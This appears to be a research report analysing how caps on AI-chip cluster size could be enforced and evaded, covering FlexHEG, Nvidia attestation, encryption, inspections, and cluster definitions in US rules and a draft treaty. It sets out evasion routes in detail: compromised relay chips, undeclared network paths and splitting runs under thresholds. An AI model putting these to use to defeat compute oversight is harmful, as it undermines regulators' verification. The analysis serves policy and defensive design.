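| Network adapter | between servers or racks | NVLink traffic does not pass through it |
| Switch | those that pass through it | the owner can use a different switch |
| AI chip | all links out of the chip | needs the manufacturer and takes years |

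Petrie and Aarne consider the network adapter the most promising component for outside developers to modify. It already carries the traffic between servers, and modern adapters have encryption circuits that handle up to 800 gigabits per second. Data-centre operators can also replace it, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks.

But an adapter cannot divide a high-bandwidth domain. The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack can all reach one another over NVLink without using their adapters, so adapters could limit only the number of connected racks. This hardly matters for a cap of 256 chips, which would allow three racks, or 216 GPUs, but adapters could not enforce a cap of eight. A retrofitted adapter may also be easier to detach from the chip, so the enclosure would have to protect both.

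Enforcing a cap at the switches works poorly if the owner can buy ordinary switches elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues also worry about how it would affect customers who use the same equipment for other purposes. Encryption at the chip makes a compliant switch unnecessary in most cases.

The AI chip is in principle the best place to enforce a cap, because every connection starts or ends there. The 2024 proposal favours a mechanism on each accelerator as the simplest way to make them all comply. But Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would not have been complete before the end of 2028. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which explains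 much of their interest in adapters. They think a retrofit could take two to four years if integration is straightforward.

### Slowing the chip instead of its links

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, test ways to slow a GPU while it is running, including by restricting its "interconnect". They use that term for the network inside the chip that joins its processor cores to a shared cache, so the restriction does not limit the chip's links to other chips.

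Their four preferred methods restrict the chip's internal memory and leave its arithmetic circuits alone. The aim is to slow an AI system that may be misbehaving without disabling the chip for other work. In simulations of an A100 running language models, cutting the shared cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80 per cent while the model was reading a prompt, but by only 3 per cent while it was generating an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 3 per cent during reading and 80 per cent during generation. The simulations did not cover training.

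A chip slowed in this way could still join a cluster of any size, so this is not an adjustable cap. But one of the circuits, which limits how often the cache can send data, might be useful for capping bandwidth. Ma and colleagues note that it could also control other buffers in a GPU. It needs only about 260 one-bit storage cells for each of the cache's 40 sections, so if a similar circuit worked on external links, slowing them would take little extra hardware. The difficulty would be preventing the owner from interfering with the circuit, since Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip.

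### Stolen authorising keys

Anyone who obtains the key that authorises new caps could raise the limit on every chip that accepts it, without opening any enclosures. The rightful holder could also misuse the key, for example to shrink a foreign competitor's clusters. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether remote adjustments can be made secure enough to stop even a moderately well-resourced attacker.

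The FlexHEG reports propose that changing the cap should require signatures from several parties. Suppose each party's key has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If a single key controlled the cap, the annual risk of thieves being able to change it would be 2 per cent. If a change required three of five keys, the risk would be about 0.008 per cent. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which would not be true if all five parties stored their keys in the same faulty product.

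Requiring several signatures also makes misuse harder, since three parties would have to agree to it. But any three could block a change, including an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different requirements for different updates, so adjusting a number within a set range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

### Compromised chips as relays

The cap also depends on every chip in a group working as designed. A compromised chip may still have valid keys, so its peers will continue to authenticate it. If it can pass decrypted data to a compromised chip in another group, the two groups can work on one training run while the authority's records still list them as separate. Encryption does not prevent this, because the data escapes after a permitted chip has decrypted it.

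In the example with 16 chips, an attacker would need to compromise two chips, one in each group. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this could make a connection limit much easier to defeat than a mechanism that an attacker must break on every device, such as a licence that each chip needs to run.

The saving grows with the size of the groups. Suppose an owner has 10,240 chips in 40 groups of 256, and that compromising a chip costs $100,000. Defeating a licence on every chip would cost about $1 billion, while compromising one chip in each group would cost $4 million. A few relays might not carry enough data for every kind of training, but the previous section's example suggests that the bandwidth of one ordinary adapter per group can be enough for data parallelism.

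Petrie and Aarne, like CNAS, accept protection that is too expensive for most attackers to break. For a connection limit, however, the cost that matters is the cost of compromising a few dozen chips. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

The protocol has a related weakness. Each chip uses a single session key for all its peers, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. A compromised chip therefore has the keys to read and forge its peers' messages. As a partial remedy, each chip could occasionally use its secret identity key to sign a summary of what it has sent. This would expose forged messages but would not stop a relay from passing on genuine ones.

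The main defence against relays is a physical enclosure designed to show signs of tampering or, more ambitiously, to erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip when someone breaks in. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips.

Inspections work less well against relays than against widespread tampering. If all 10,240 chips had been compromised, inspecting one would be enough, assuming inspectors always recognise tampering. If only 40 had been compromised, a random sample of 100 would have about a one in three chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need to check about 740 chips for a 95 per cent chance.

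The owner might also claim that the compromised chips were lost or broken. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, a cluster of this size would have about 1,000 GPU problems a year, so 40 missing chips might not stand out. Inspectors would have to account for broken chips as well as working ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could regularly report that its enclosure is intact, and that someone should investigate any chip that stops reporting.

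In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues conclude that early versions of FlexHEG will probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of every device's owner and location. In the original idea, the devices would enforce the rules themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were.

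## Switches, cables and adapters that nobody verifies

FlexHEG is still mostly a design, but data centres already use Nvidia's confidential computing, in which GPUs prove their identity and encrypt their connections. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the server's operator cannot read, and this protection extends to the GPUs assigned to it. Nvidia did not design the system to limit clusters, but it is a good guide to what a remote verifier can currently learn about a group of connected chips.

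### What Nvidia's systems verify

In the Hopper generation, confidential computing covers at most one server with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPUs and the host processor encrypt the data they exchange. The GPUs do not encrypt the data they send one another over NVLink.

Nvidia's usual security model treats NVLink and its switches as untrusted, so a GPU must encrypt anything it sends over them. On Hopper this slows some work because the data must pass through an extra circuit, according to Nvidia's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*. Nvidia therefore trusts the links and switches in the eight-GPU mode. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic and calls the design an explicit trade-off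 between performance and security.

Because the Hopper switches handle readable data, the verification software has to check them too. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, which documents the software, it counts the GPUs and switches, confirms that each is in the right mode, and checks signed evidence from the GPUs and then from the switches. It then compares the connections between them with the expected configuration. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a healthy server with all five stages marked successful. None of the stages covers network adapters, cables or anything outside the server.

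Blackwell GPUs do encrypt NVLink traffic, again in groups of up to eight. A switch between them cannot decrypt the data it carries, so it matters much less whether the switch is genuine. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes the evidence for a Blackwell system as a signed report from the GPU combined with measurements from the host processor, and does not mention the switches.

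With Rubin, the group grows to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts all of its NVLink traffic. Nvidia explains that separate InfiniBand and Ethernet networks connect the racks, and its claims about confidential computing cover only what is inside each rack.

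Ansari, relying on a 2024 source, wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support work on several GPUs. Nvidia's products already supported this by then, but the wider objection still holds, because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips and the largest group Nvidia describes has 72.

Network parts can also sign evidence. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch, three generations of ConnectX network adapters, and the BlueField-3 network processor. Nvidia also publishes reference values for the firmware of host processors and of the small management computers built into servers. A verifier could therefore check most of the active Nvidia parts in a server, although the Hopper tool checks only GPUs and NVLink switches.

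An adapter's evidence contains little information about the network around it. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the full contents of this evidence for the ConnectX-9, the adapter in the Rubin rack. The roughly 20 measurements cover the adapter's model, firmware, hardware configuration and settings, and whether anyone has unlocked it for debugging. None of them identifies the device at the other end of the cable.

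### Genuine parts and complete lists

Even if every declared part passes these checks, the verifier of a cluster-size limit must also know that no other parts are connected, and signatures from the declared parts can't show that.

Inside a Hopper server, comparing the actual configuration with the expected one helps show that no extra GPUs are connected. A GPU has a fixed number of NVLink ports. If the expected configuration accounts for all of them, and each leads to a verified switch whose own ports are all accounted for, no port is left for a ninth GPU. The data-centre network has no equivalent check, because an adapter's port leads to a switch that can connect to any number of other machines.

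The check is also limited by its timing. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, which suits a customer deciding whether it is safe to hand over a decryption key. A regulator would care just as much about a connection someone added a week later. Repeating the check would be easy, but it would only test the same properties of the same parts.

The biggest difficulty is that confidential computing protects the customer from the operator, but a cap on connections has to stop both from bypassing it. Data leaves a Blackwell GPU encrypted, and the customer's virtual machine decrypts it. The customer's software can then send the data to any computer on the network, which is ordinary use and breaks no protection.

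A regulator could close this gap by approving the software in the virtual machine, since the host processor signs a measurement of what it loaded. Approved software could refuse to communicate with undeclared machines. Intel, which runs a service that checks host processors and Nvidia GPUs together, points out that trust in the GPU depends on the host processor anyway. But the regulator would then have to review every large developer's training software, and review it again after every change.

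The signatures also depend on Nvidia's firmware working as described, which outsiders can only partly check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the GPU's kernel module is the system's only open-source component. The researchers had to piece together the rest from experiments, scattered documents and informed speculation. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system isn't designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which fits CNAS's warning about attackers who have physical possession of the chip.

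### The parts outside the check

**Ethernet and InfiniBand switches.** Nvidia's list of network devices that sign evidence includes no Ethernet or InfiniBand switch. A signature would help only a little, because a genuine switch with approved firmware still sends packets wherever its owner's settings direct them. Operators often divide one physical network into several by changing settings, so two clusters that look separate may share all their network equipment. A governance scheme has to assume that the declared settings are accurate and will not change. If either assumption is wrong, the effective cluster includes every chip the switches can reach.

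**Optical circuit switches** join one optical fibre to another by redirecting the light, without reading the packets it carries. The connection looks like one continuous fibre to the adapters at either end, so even adapters that report their neighbours would not report the switch. Inspectors therefore have to assume that the switch is still in the position the owner declared. If that position changes, the cluster's layout changes without anyone moving a cable, and photographs of the cabling would still be accurate.

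**Adapters from other makers.** A signed statement is useful only if the verifier has the maker's public keys and a list of its approved firmware. Nvidia supplies both for its own devices. It publishes the list in a standard format called CoRIM, and its devices provide evidence on request through a standard protocol called SPDM, so other organisations can build their own verifiers. Other manufacturers of adapters or switches could adopt the same standards, but the verifier would still have to decide whether to trust each manufacturer's keys and firmware. O'Gara and colleagues list the secure identification of mixed equipment as an open research question.

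If an adapter provides no evidence, the verifier has to assume that its declared speed and number of ports are correct. An undeclared adapter is a worse problem, because the verifier will never request evidence from it. In both cases, the cluster could have more outside bandwidth than the regulator thinks.

**Cables.** A passive copper cable or a plain optical fibre has no processor, so it cannot sign anything. An active cable has electronics that boost or convert the signal, and these could in principle hold a key, but the key would identify only the cable, not the machines it joins. The scheme therefore depends on each cable running where the owner's plan shows it. If a cable leads to another cluster instead, the plan understates the size of both clusters. Having the devices at the two ends authenticate each other is more useful, because the cable's identity then doesn't matter.

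**The host processor.** A GPU can always reach the network through its host, and in confidential mode it may have no other route. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that this mode blocks direct transfers between a network adapter and a GPU's memory. Data going to a GPU in another server has to pass through both hosts. The scheme therefore has to assume that the owner has declared every network port the host can use. Servers usually also have a management computer with a separate network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs block this computer's access to customer data, but that does not restrict what the host's software sends through the other ports.

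The detour through the host is slow, but not slow enough to serve as a cap. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s one way between a host and a single GPU in confidential mode. Elsewhere they give 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s with confidential mode off. Even at 3.5 GB/s each, 256 GPUs could together send nearly 900 GB/s, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's example of a sealed pod allowed 1 GB/s for the whole group.

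### Two declared clusters and an undeclared path

Suppose a rule limits clusters to 256 chips, and an owner declares two separate clusters of 256 H100s, each made up of 32 eight-GPU servers. An undeclared path connects their networks, and the owner uses it to train one 400-billion-parameter model on all 512 chips.

As with the two sealed pods, each cluster has to send 800 GB of gradients to the other in every training step. If the path between them carries 50 GB/s each way, like the single bridge in that example, a step of two million tokens takes about 39 seconds, compared with 47 seconds on one cluster alone. If the path is as fast as the eight adapters of a single server, the step takes about 25 seconds, so adding the second cluster nearly doubles training speed.

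Every attestation succeeds. The 64 servers produce valid signatures for 512 GPUs and 256 NVLink switches, and the connections inside each server match the expected configuration. All of this evidence is true, but the owner's declaration is false because it leaves out the path.

| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Attestation of GPUs and NVLink switches | nothing unusual |
| Attestation of network adapters | nothing unusual, since it does not cover the far end of the cable |
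| Inspectors' count of the chips | 256 in each cluster, as declared |
| Power use of either cluster | a normal training run |
| The owner's map of the network | two separate clusters |
| Neighbour lists and traffic records from the switches | the path, if it crosses those switches and the owner has not altered the records |
| Power use of both clusters, compared | possibly a shared rhythm |
| Independent measurement of traffic on the path | about 1.8 petabytes a day each way, at the slower speed |
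| A re-run of some declared training steps | results that do not match the owner's records |

The shared rhythm would come from the gradient exchange. With the slower path, both clusters compute for about 23 seconds and then wait for 16. Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs draw less power while waiting, so both clusters' power use should dip together at each step. Two unrelated training runs would be unlikely to stay synchronised for days. The pattern would be weaker if the software overlapped the exchange with computing. Comparing the two clusters' power use in this way appears to be untested, and Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate even for the simpler task of recognising AI training from power use.

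A re-run is more convincing because it doesn't depend on finding the path. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the owner keep a record of what the chips have done and that a verifier repeat part of the work in a data centre both sides trust. In this example, half the gradients behind every update came from the other cluster, so repeating a step with only one cluster's declared data would produce different parameters. But the method needs detailed records and a data centre secure enough to satisfy both sides, which the paper calls "a tall order".

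Whoever installed the path could also reveal it, as could the engineers running the training software, who would know that it was using 512 chips. The same paper expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and they require no new hardware.

### Encrypted links

If governed chips encrypted everything they sent, using keys issued by an authority, neither cluster could read the other's data and the undeclared path would be of little use. This would deal with every part in the previous list except the host processor, which needs its own restrictions or approved software.

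Asad and Grunseid provide a first measurement of how much Blackwell's encryption slows training, comparing eight GPUs with the protection on and off. With it on, a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13 per cent longer, and a mixture-of-experts model took 11 per cent longer. The slowdown rose to 24 per cent when the first model used 8-bit arithmetic, because the encrypted traffic then made up a larger share of a shorter step. They attribute the whole slowdown to communication between the GPUs.

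These figures are well above Petrie and Aarne's estimate that encryption would use about 3.4 per cent of an H100's computing capacity, but they measure a different loss. Petrie and Aarne counted the arithmetic that encryption requires. On Blackwell, that arithmetic takes almost none of the user's computing capacity, but encryption slows the links. Asad and Grunseid summarise the loss for an all-reduce as 10 per cent, but the speeds they list, 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it, give a loss of about 16 per cent. A very small transfer between two GPUs took four times as long with encryption. The switches also can no longer copy one GPU's data to several others at once.

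The slowdown between servers is probably much greater at present. Training DeepSeek-V3 generated about 307 GB of traffic per GPU in a 20-second step. Sending that through a 10 GB/s host connection would take 31 seconds.

A newer standard called TDISP should remove much of this delay. It lets a protected virtual machine accept GPUs and network adapters as trusted devices, so that they could exchange data directly again. Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware and drivers needed for TDISP are not yet available on the system they tested. TDISP would help a regulator by making the adapter one of the verified devices, but it would also make large clusters more practical in confidential mode.

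Today's products leave the choice of keys to the customer, who decides which machines to trust, and nobody counts those machines. Even if an authority counted them, a compromised chip with valid keys could pass data on, as described earlier.

### Limits on every exit from the chip

A chip can limit its own outside traffic without identifying the switches or cables attached to it, so data leaves slowly whatever the owner connects. The limit has to cover NVLink, the route to the network adapters, and PCIe, because one unrestricted exit would defeat it.

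A limit on each chip has to be much lower than a limit shared by a group. If 256 chips could each send 1 GB/s to the outside, the two clusters could exchange their gradients in about three seconds. To keep the whole group to 1 GB/s without any coordination, each chip would be limited to about 4 MB/s. If every chip loaded only its own part of a model, loading would take no longer than under a shared limit. But if one chip handled all of the group's communication, for example to save the results of a simulation, it would be 256 times slower than a shared limit would allow.

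The chip also has to distinguish traffic inside the group, which is allowed to run at full speed, from traffic to the outside, so it again needs keys or a fixed list of members. Ansari rates networking limits in the chip as speculative, the lowest of four feasibility grades, and limits imposed by external equipment as achievable in the near term.

Existing GPUs have part of what a measurement would need. Ansari reports that the H100 contains counters for NVLink and PCIe traffic, but considers them the weakest basis for governance because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns off its performance counters in full confidential computing mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A chip designed for governance would need separate counters that only protected firmware could read.

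### Enclosures and inspections

A sealed enclosure reduces the number of parts that anyone has to verify. In a Rubin rack, the NVLink switches and cables could all be inside the seal, leaving only the seal and the outside connections to check. The adapters of the rack's 72 GPUs can send 14,400 GB/s one way over those connections. The enclosure doesn't slow this traffic, so it has to be combined with a bandwidth limit on the outside connections.

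Repairs would be the main running cost. At the failure rate Meta reported, the two clusters in the example would have about 52 GPU problems a year. Only some would require new hardware, but each replacement would mean opening a seal in front of someone the regulator trusts. The enclosures' security is also unproven. The FlexHEG designers expect a high standard of physical protection to take several years. Ansari argues that governance should aim for enclosures that show tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than ones nobody can open.

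Ansari classes physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. These checks would find nothing in the example, because no chip has moved.

To find the path, inspectors have to trace connections. A full-speed network for 256 GPUs, built from two tiers of 64-port switches, needs 256 cables from the servers to the first tier and another 256 between the tiers. The two clusters therefore have about 1,000 cables, not counting storage and management networks. If the path is a single cable, a random sample of 100 has about a one in ten chance of including it. Inspectors would do better to examine every connection that leaves each room, since there are fewer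 of those. They would still miss a connection made after they left, or one that existed only in the settings of a shared switch.

### Independent traffic monitoring

A regulator could instead place its own equipment on the connections that leave each cluster and measure how much data passes. It would not need to read the data, so the owner could keep it encrypted.

Gradients are easy to distinguish from text by volume. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of a model with 229 billion parameters, eight B200s in confidential mode produced at most 5,717 tokens per second. At that rate, 32 eight-GPU servers would output about 0.7 megabytes per second, at four bytes per token. The undeclared path averages about 20 GB/s each way, more than 25,000 times as much. Saved copies of a training run are larger than text, but a cluster that saved five terabytes every hour would send only about a fifteenth of the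 path's daily traffic.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* bases a proposal on this large gap, with the example of 128 chips that have fast internal links and only enough outside bandwidth for text. According to the paper, this is likely possible with minor changes to existing technology if the verifier has physical access and can monitor the site. The verifier would not need access to the owner's code.

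Cloud companies already collect some of the same information. According to Ansari, their records include how GPUs are networked and how much bandwidth they use. Ansari also reports that software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But those tests involved operators who were not trying to deceive anyone, and the records do not cover companies that own their chips. A regulator that suspected such a company would need its own sealed monitors, and no one has published an estimate of what these would cost for a large site.

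Monitors can measure only the connections they are attached to. In the example, monitors at the declared exits would record normal traffic while the gradients took the undeclared path, so an inspection has to find all the exits before monitoring begins. A limit on traffic volume would also miss two clusters that could train together while exchanging far less than 20 GB/s.

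## Cluster limits in reporting rules, export rules and draft treaties

In the example of two declared clusters of 256 chips, the owner broke the rule because an undeclared path turned them into one cluster of 512. Whether a path does that depends partly on how the rule defines a cluster, which can turn on how fast the path is or how close together the chips are. Governments and researchers have written very different definitions since 2023. One takes effect at 17 H100s in the same building, and another at about 101,000.

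### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies, other organisations and individuals that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the US government. The order did not limit a cluster's size.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if

- its machines were in a single data centre,
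- networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively", and
- its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast enough links joins them. Without that word, an owner could have argued that servers communicating only through switches are not connected to each other. The order does not specify whether 100 Gbit/s applies to each link or to all the links together, or whether it counts traffic in one direction or both.

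The definition had the same weakness as the 2022 export test for chips, because a cluster that failed any one of the three conditions escaped it. The computing threshold was also so high that DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 2 per cent of the required speed.

The order's location condition is now the most outdated, because it would have treated GPUs in two data centres as two clusters, however many there were and even if they ran as one. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber started selling a system that runs GPUs in two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one logical cluster. WEKA, which supplies the storage, lists a bandwidth of 136,000 Gbit/s and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). Most of the round trip is the time light needs to cover the distance. At that bandwidth,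 the 800 GB of gradients in the earlier examples would cross in about 0.05 seconds, or 0.1 if the figure counts both directions.

The order also required American developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the training took place. A cluster just large enough to be reportable, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would take about a month to perform that many operations. A developer who divided the run between two unreported sites would still have had to report the model.

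The order had no such backstop for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring the cloud companies to report these customers' large training runs. Under the order's interim test, a run was covered only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer's run split across two sites could therefore have gone unreported, even if it was large enough to be reportable in a single data centre.

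### Two halls and a link at the threshold

Suppose a company has two halls in one data centre, each with 60,000 H100s on a 400 Gbit/s network. Each hall can perform 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, below the threshold, but together they reach 1.2 × 10^20. The company joins them with a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s one way, a standard speed for network equipment. The order covered only networking of "over" 100 Gbit/s, so the halls count as two clusters and the company has nothing to report.

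This result is sensible when the halls are connected by a single link. If they train the 400-billion-parameter model together, with batches of 63 million tokens like DeepSeek's, each hall computes for about 3.2 seconds per step, but exchanging 800 GB of gradients over the link takes 64 seconds. One hall working alone would finish the whole step in 6.3 seconds, so the company gains nothing by using both.

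But a company with 120,000 GPUs is very unlikely to install just one cable. With 100 links of the same speed, the exchange takes 0.64 seconds and the step takes 3.8, so the two halls train about two-thirds faster than one. About 20 links would be enough for the two halls to match the speed of one. If the 100 Gbit/s figure applies to the links' total speed, the company has to report, but if it applies to each link, the company has nothing to report even though its 120,000 chips effectively form one cluster. The per-link reading doesn't work for a large data centre, because the speed of one link there doesn't indicate the capacity of the whole connection.

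In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the bandwidth figure to more than 300 Gbit/s. Network equipment commonly runs at 100, 200 or 400 Gbit/s, so the main effect would have been to stop counting 200-gigabit links. That would have spared owners of older equipment but made the problem of the two halls worse. A hundred 200-gigabit links would exchange the gradients in a third of a second, and none of them would count if the bandwidth figure applies to each link separately.

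The proposed definition also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so it would have covered two distant sites joined by fast enough links. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Pods that can send text but not gradients

A treaty could reduce disputes over which links count by making every outside link very slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* develops this idea for a possible agreement between rival governments, such as the United States and China. Each pod of 128 chips would have an outside link fast enough to carry text, but so slow that training across several pods would take about 100 times as long as on an ordinary cluster.

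The Bureau of Industry and Security's 1 GB/s pod would fall short of that target. In the earlier example, it stretched a training step from 23 seconds to 823, a slowdown of about 35 times.

The necessary cap depends on how the owner divides the training. Suppose two pods of 128 H100s train the 400-billion-parameter model, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. With unrestricted links, they would process about 43,000 tokens per second. In pipeline parallelism, each token sends about 33 kilobytes across the boundary in each direction, so full speed requires 1.4 gigabytes per second each way. A cap at a hundredth of that is 14 megabytes per second, or 112 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Data parallelism with batches of 63 million tokens needs a tighter cap, about 43 Mbit/s each way, because the pods exchange gradients less often.

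A bandwidth cap has to be high enough to let out the text that the chips generate. At the highest rate that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s, 128 of these chips would generate about 91,000 tokens per second, or 2.9 Mbit/s at four bytes per token. A cap between roughly 3 and 43 Mbit/s would allow this and still slow standard training a hundredfold. The paper's example of a low-bandwidth setting, 1 Mbit/s, is slightly too slow for a busy pod of B200s unless the owner compresses the text, but it leaves a wide margin against training methods that send less data than standard training.

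The physical switch that would open a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours is harder to assess. Between openings, one of these pods could process about 3.7 billion tokens, almost 60 times DeepSeek's batch. That is far too much text for a single conventional update, so the openings would be of little use for standard training. They could still be useful to someone whose method needs only an occasional exchange.

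To check compliance, inspectors would count chips and trace connections, as in the previous section, and confirm that the equipment on each exit is as slow as the owner declared. They would also need a record of when someone used the switch, which cameras and seals could help provide between visits.

The pods would be one part of a wider system that the paper calls compute accounting. Each data centre would keep a register of its chips' work, which a verifier could check by re-running computations. The owner would then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

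Suppose the agreement prohibits runs of more than 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed above, such a run takes 69 million H100-hours. A site with 5,000 H100s can supply only 44 million in a year, so even with a blank register it could show that it had not completed the run that year. Two such sites can supply 88 million, which is enough for the run. *Mechanisms to Verify* also uses the figure of 5,000 chips when it warns that several modest sites could carry out a large run together.

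A limit on connections would be most useful to inspectors here. A 128-chip pod has 1.1 million chip-hours a year, and inspectors can judge it alone if it cannot usefully train with other pods. Otherwise, they have to add up the unexplained hours of every pod in the country.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the treaty and *Mechanisms to Verify*. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which would have made DeepSeek-V3's training run, at about 3.7 × 10^24, illegal.

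The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of these tests:

- they are in the same physical location,
- the bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or
- their owner has networked them to perform workloads together.

Governments would have to move covered clusters to declared facilities and allow monitoring there. The threshold is low to keep the largest unmonitored group well short of a prohibited run. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations.

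Chips that fail one test can still count as a single cluster under another. The two halls of 60,000 H100s would be a single covered cluster even with no cable between them, because they share a building. The 25 Gbit/s figure is a total, so spreading the same traffic over a hundred slow links would not change whether the chips meet it.

A dividing line of 25 Gbit/s is much too high for groups this small, though. Suppose two groups of 16 H100s in different cities use pipeline parallelism to train a model the size of Llama 2 70B. At full speed, they would process about 30,000 tokens per second and send 4 Gbit/s in each direction, which adds up to about a third of the limit. The draft would still cover the pair because they are working together, but inspectors would need evidence beyond the link's speed to show what the chips were doing.

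The draft also covers much harmless equipment. Three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building exceed the threshold, whether or not anyone has connected them, and so does a single Rubin rack. Many university departments and small companies would have to give up running their own machines. Supporters of the draft would accept this because they think a single prohibited run could be catastrophic. No government appears to have adopted the draft.

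### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States now has a rule in force that counts connected computing power, but for a different purpose. Chinese companies had been renting controlled chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). Under the January 2026 terms for H200-class chips, exporters were already asked to list remote users from China and six other countries, but only when they applied for a licence for those chips, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register.

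The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the rule aims to treat remote access in line with physical shipments. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. A company falls into this group if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

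"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 760 of them exceed the threshold. Fewer than 200 Rubin GPUs would too. In 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

A Chinese company could still rent 759 H100s without triggering the rule, enough to repeat all of DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months at DeepSeek's efficiency. The rule's stated effect is only to "undermine" such companies' ability to train advanced models, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

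The count inside one data centre does not depend on wiring. The definition contains no link speed, and 95 eight-GPU servers that have never exchanged data seem to count the same as 95 servers on a fast network. An owner cannot get below the threshold by slowing or removing connections within the building, so officials do not have to inspect those connections. Putting the chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the rule either, because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it has no minimum share of American content below which a product is exempt.

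Connections between sites do matter, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. WhiteFiber's two sites would very probably qualify. The definition has no bandwidth figure or maximum distance, so faster networks will not make it obsolete.

However, it seems to describe how a cloud company runs its sites more than how engineers train a model. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators. Each operator supplies about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold, and none shares workloads with the others. If the customer's own software exchanges updates between the sites, the effective cluster has 2,100 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. It is unclear whether the sites would then count as linked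 under the rule. Even if they did, each operator would have to know about the other two.

There is also some doubt about whose use counts towards the total. Wiley Rein describe computing power provided to "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster write of "companies". If each company is counted separately, a data centre could serve ten Chinese customers with 700 H100s each without a licence. If their use is added together, two such customers would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to raise the counting method in the public comment period, which runs until January 2027.

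### Bandwidth, location, ownership and use

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | Draft agreement, 2025 | Remote-access rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in H100s | about 101,000 | about 101,000 | more than 16 | about 760 |
| Link speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s | over 25 Gbit/s in total is sufficient | none |
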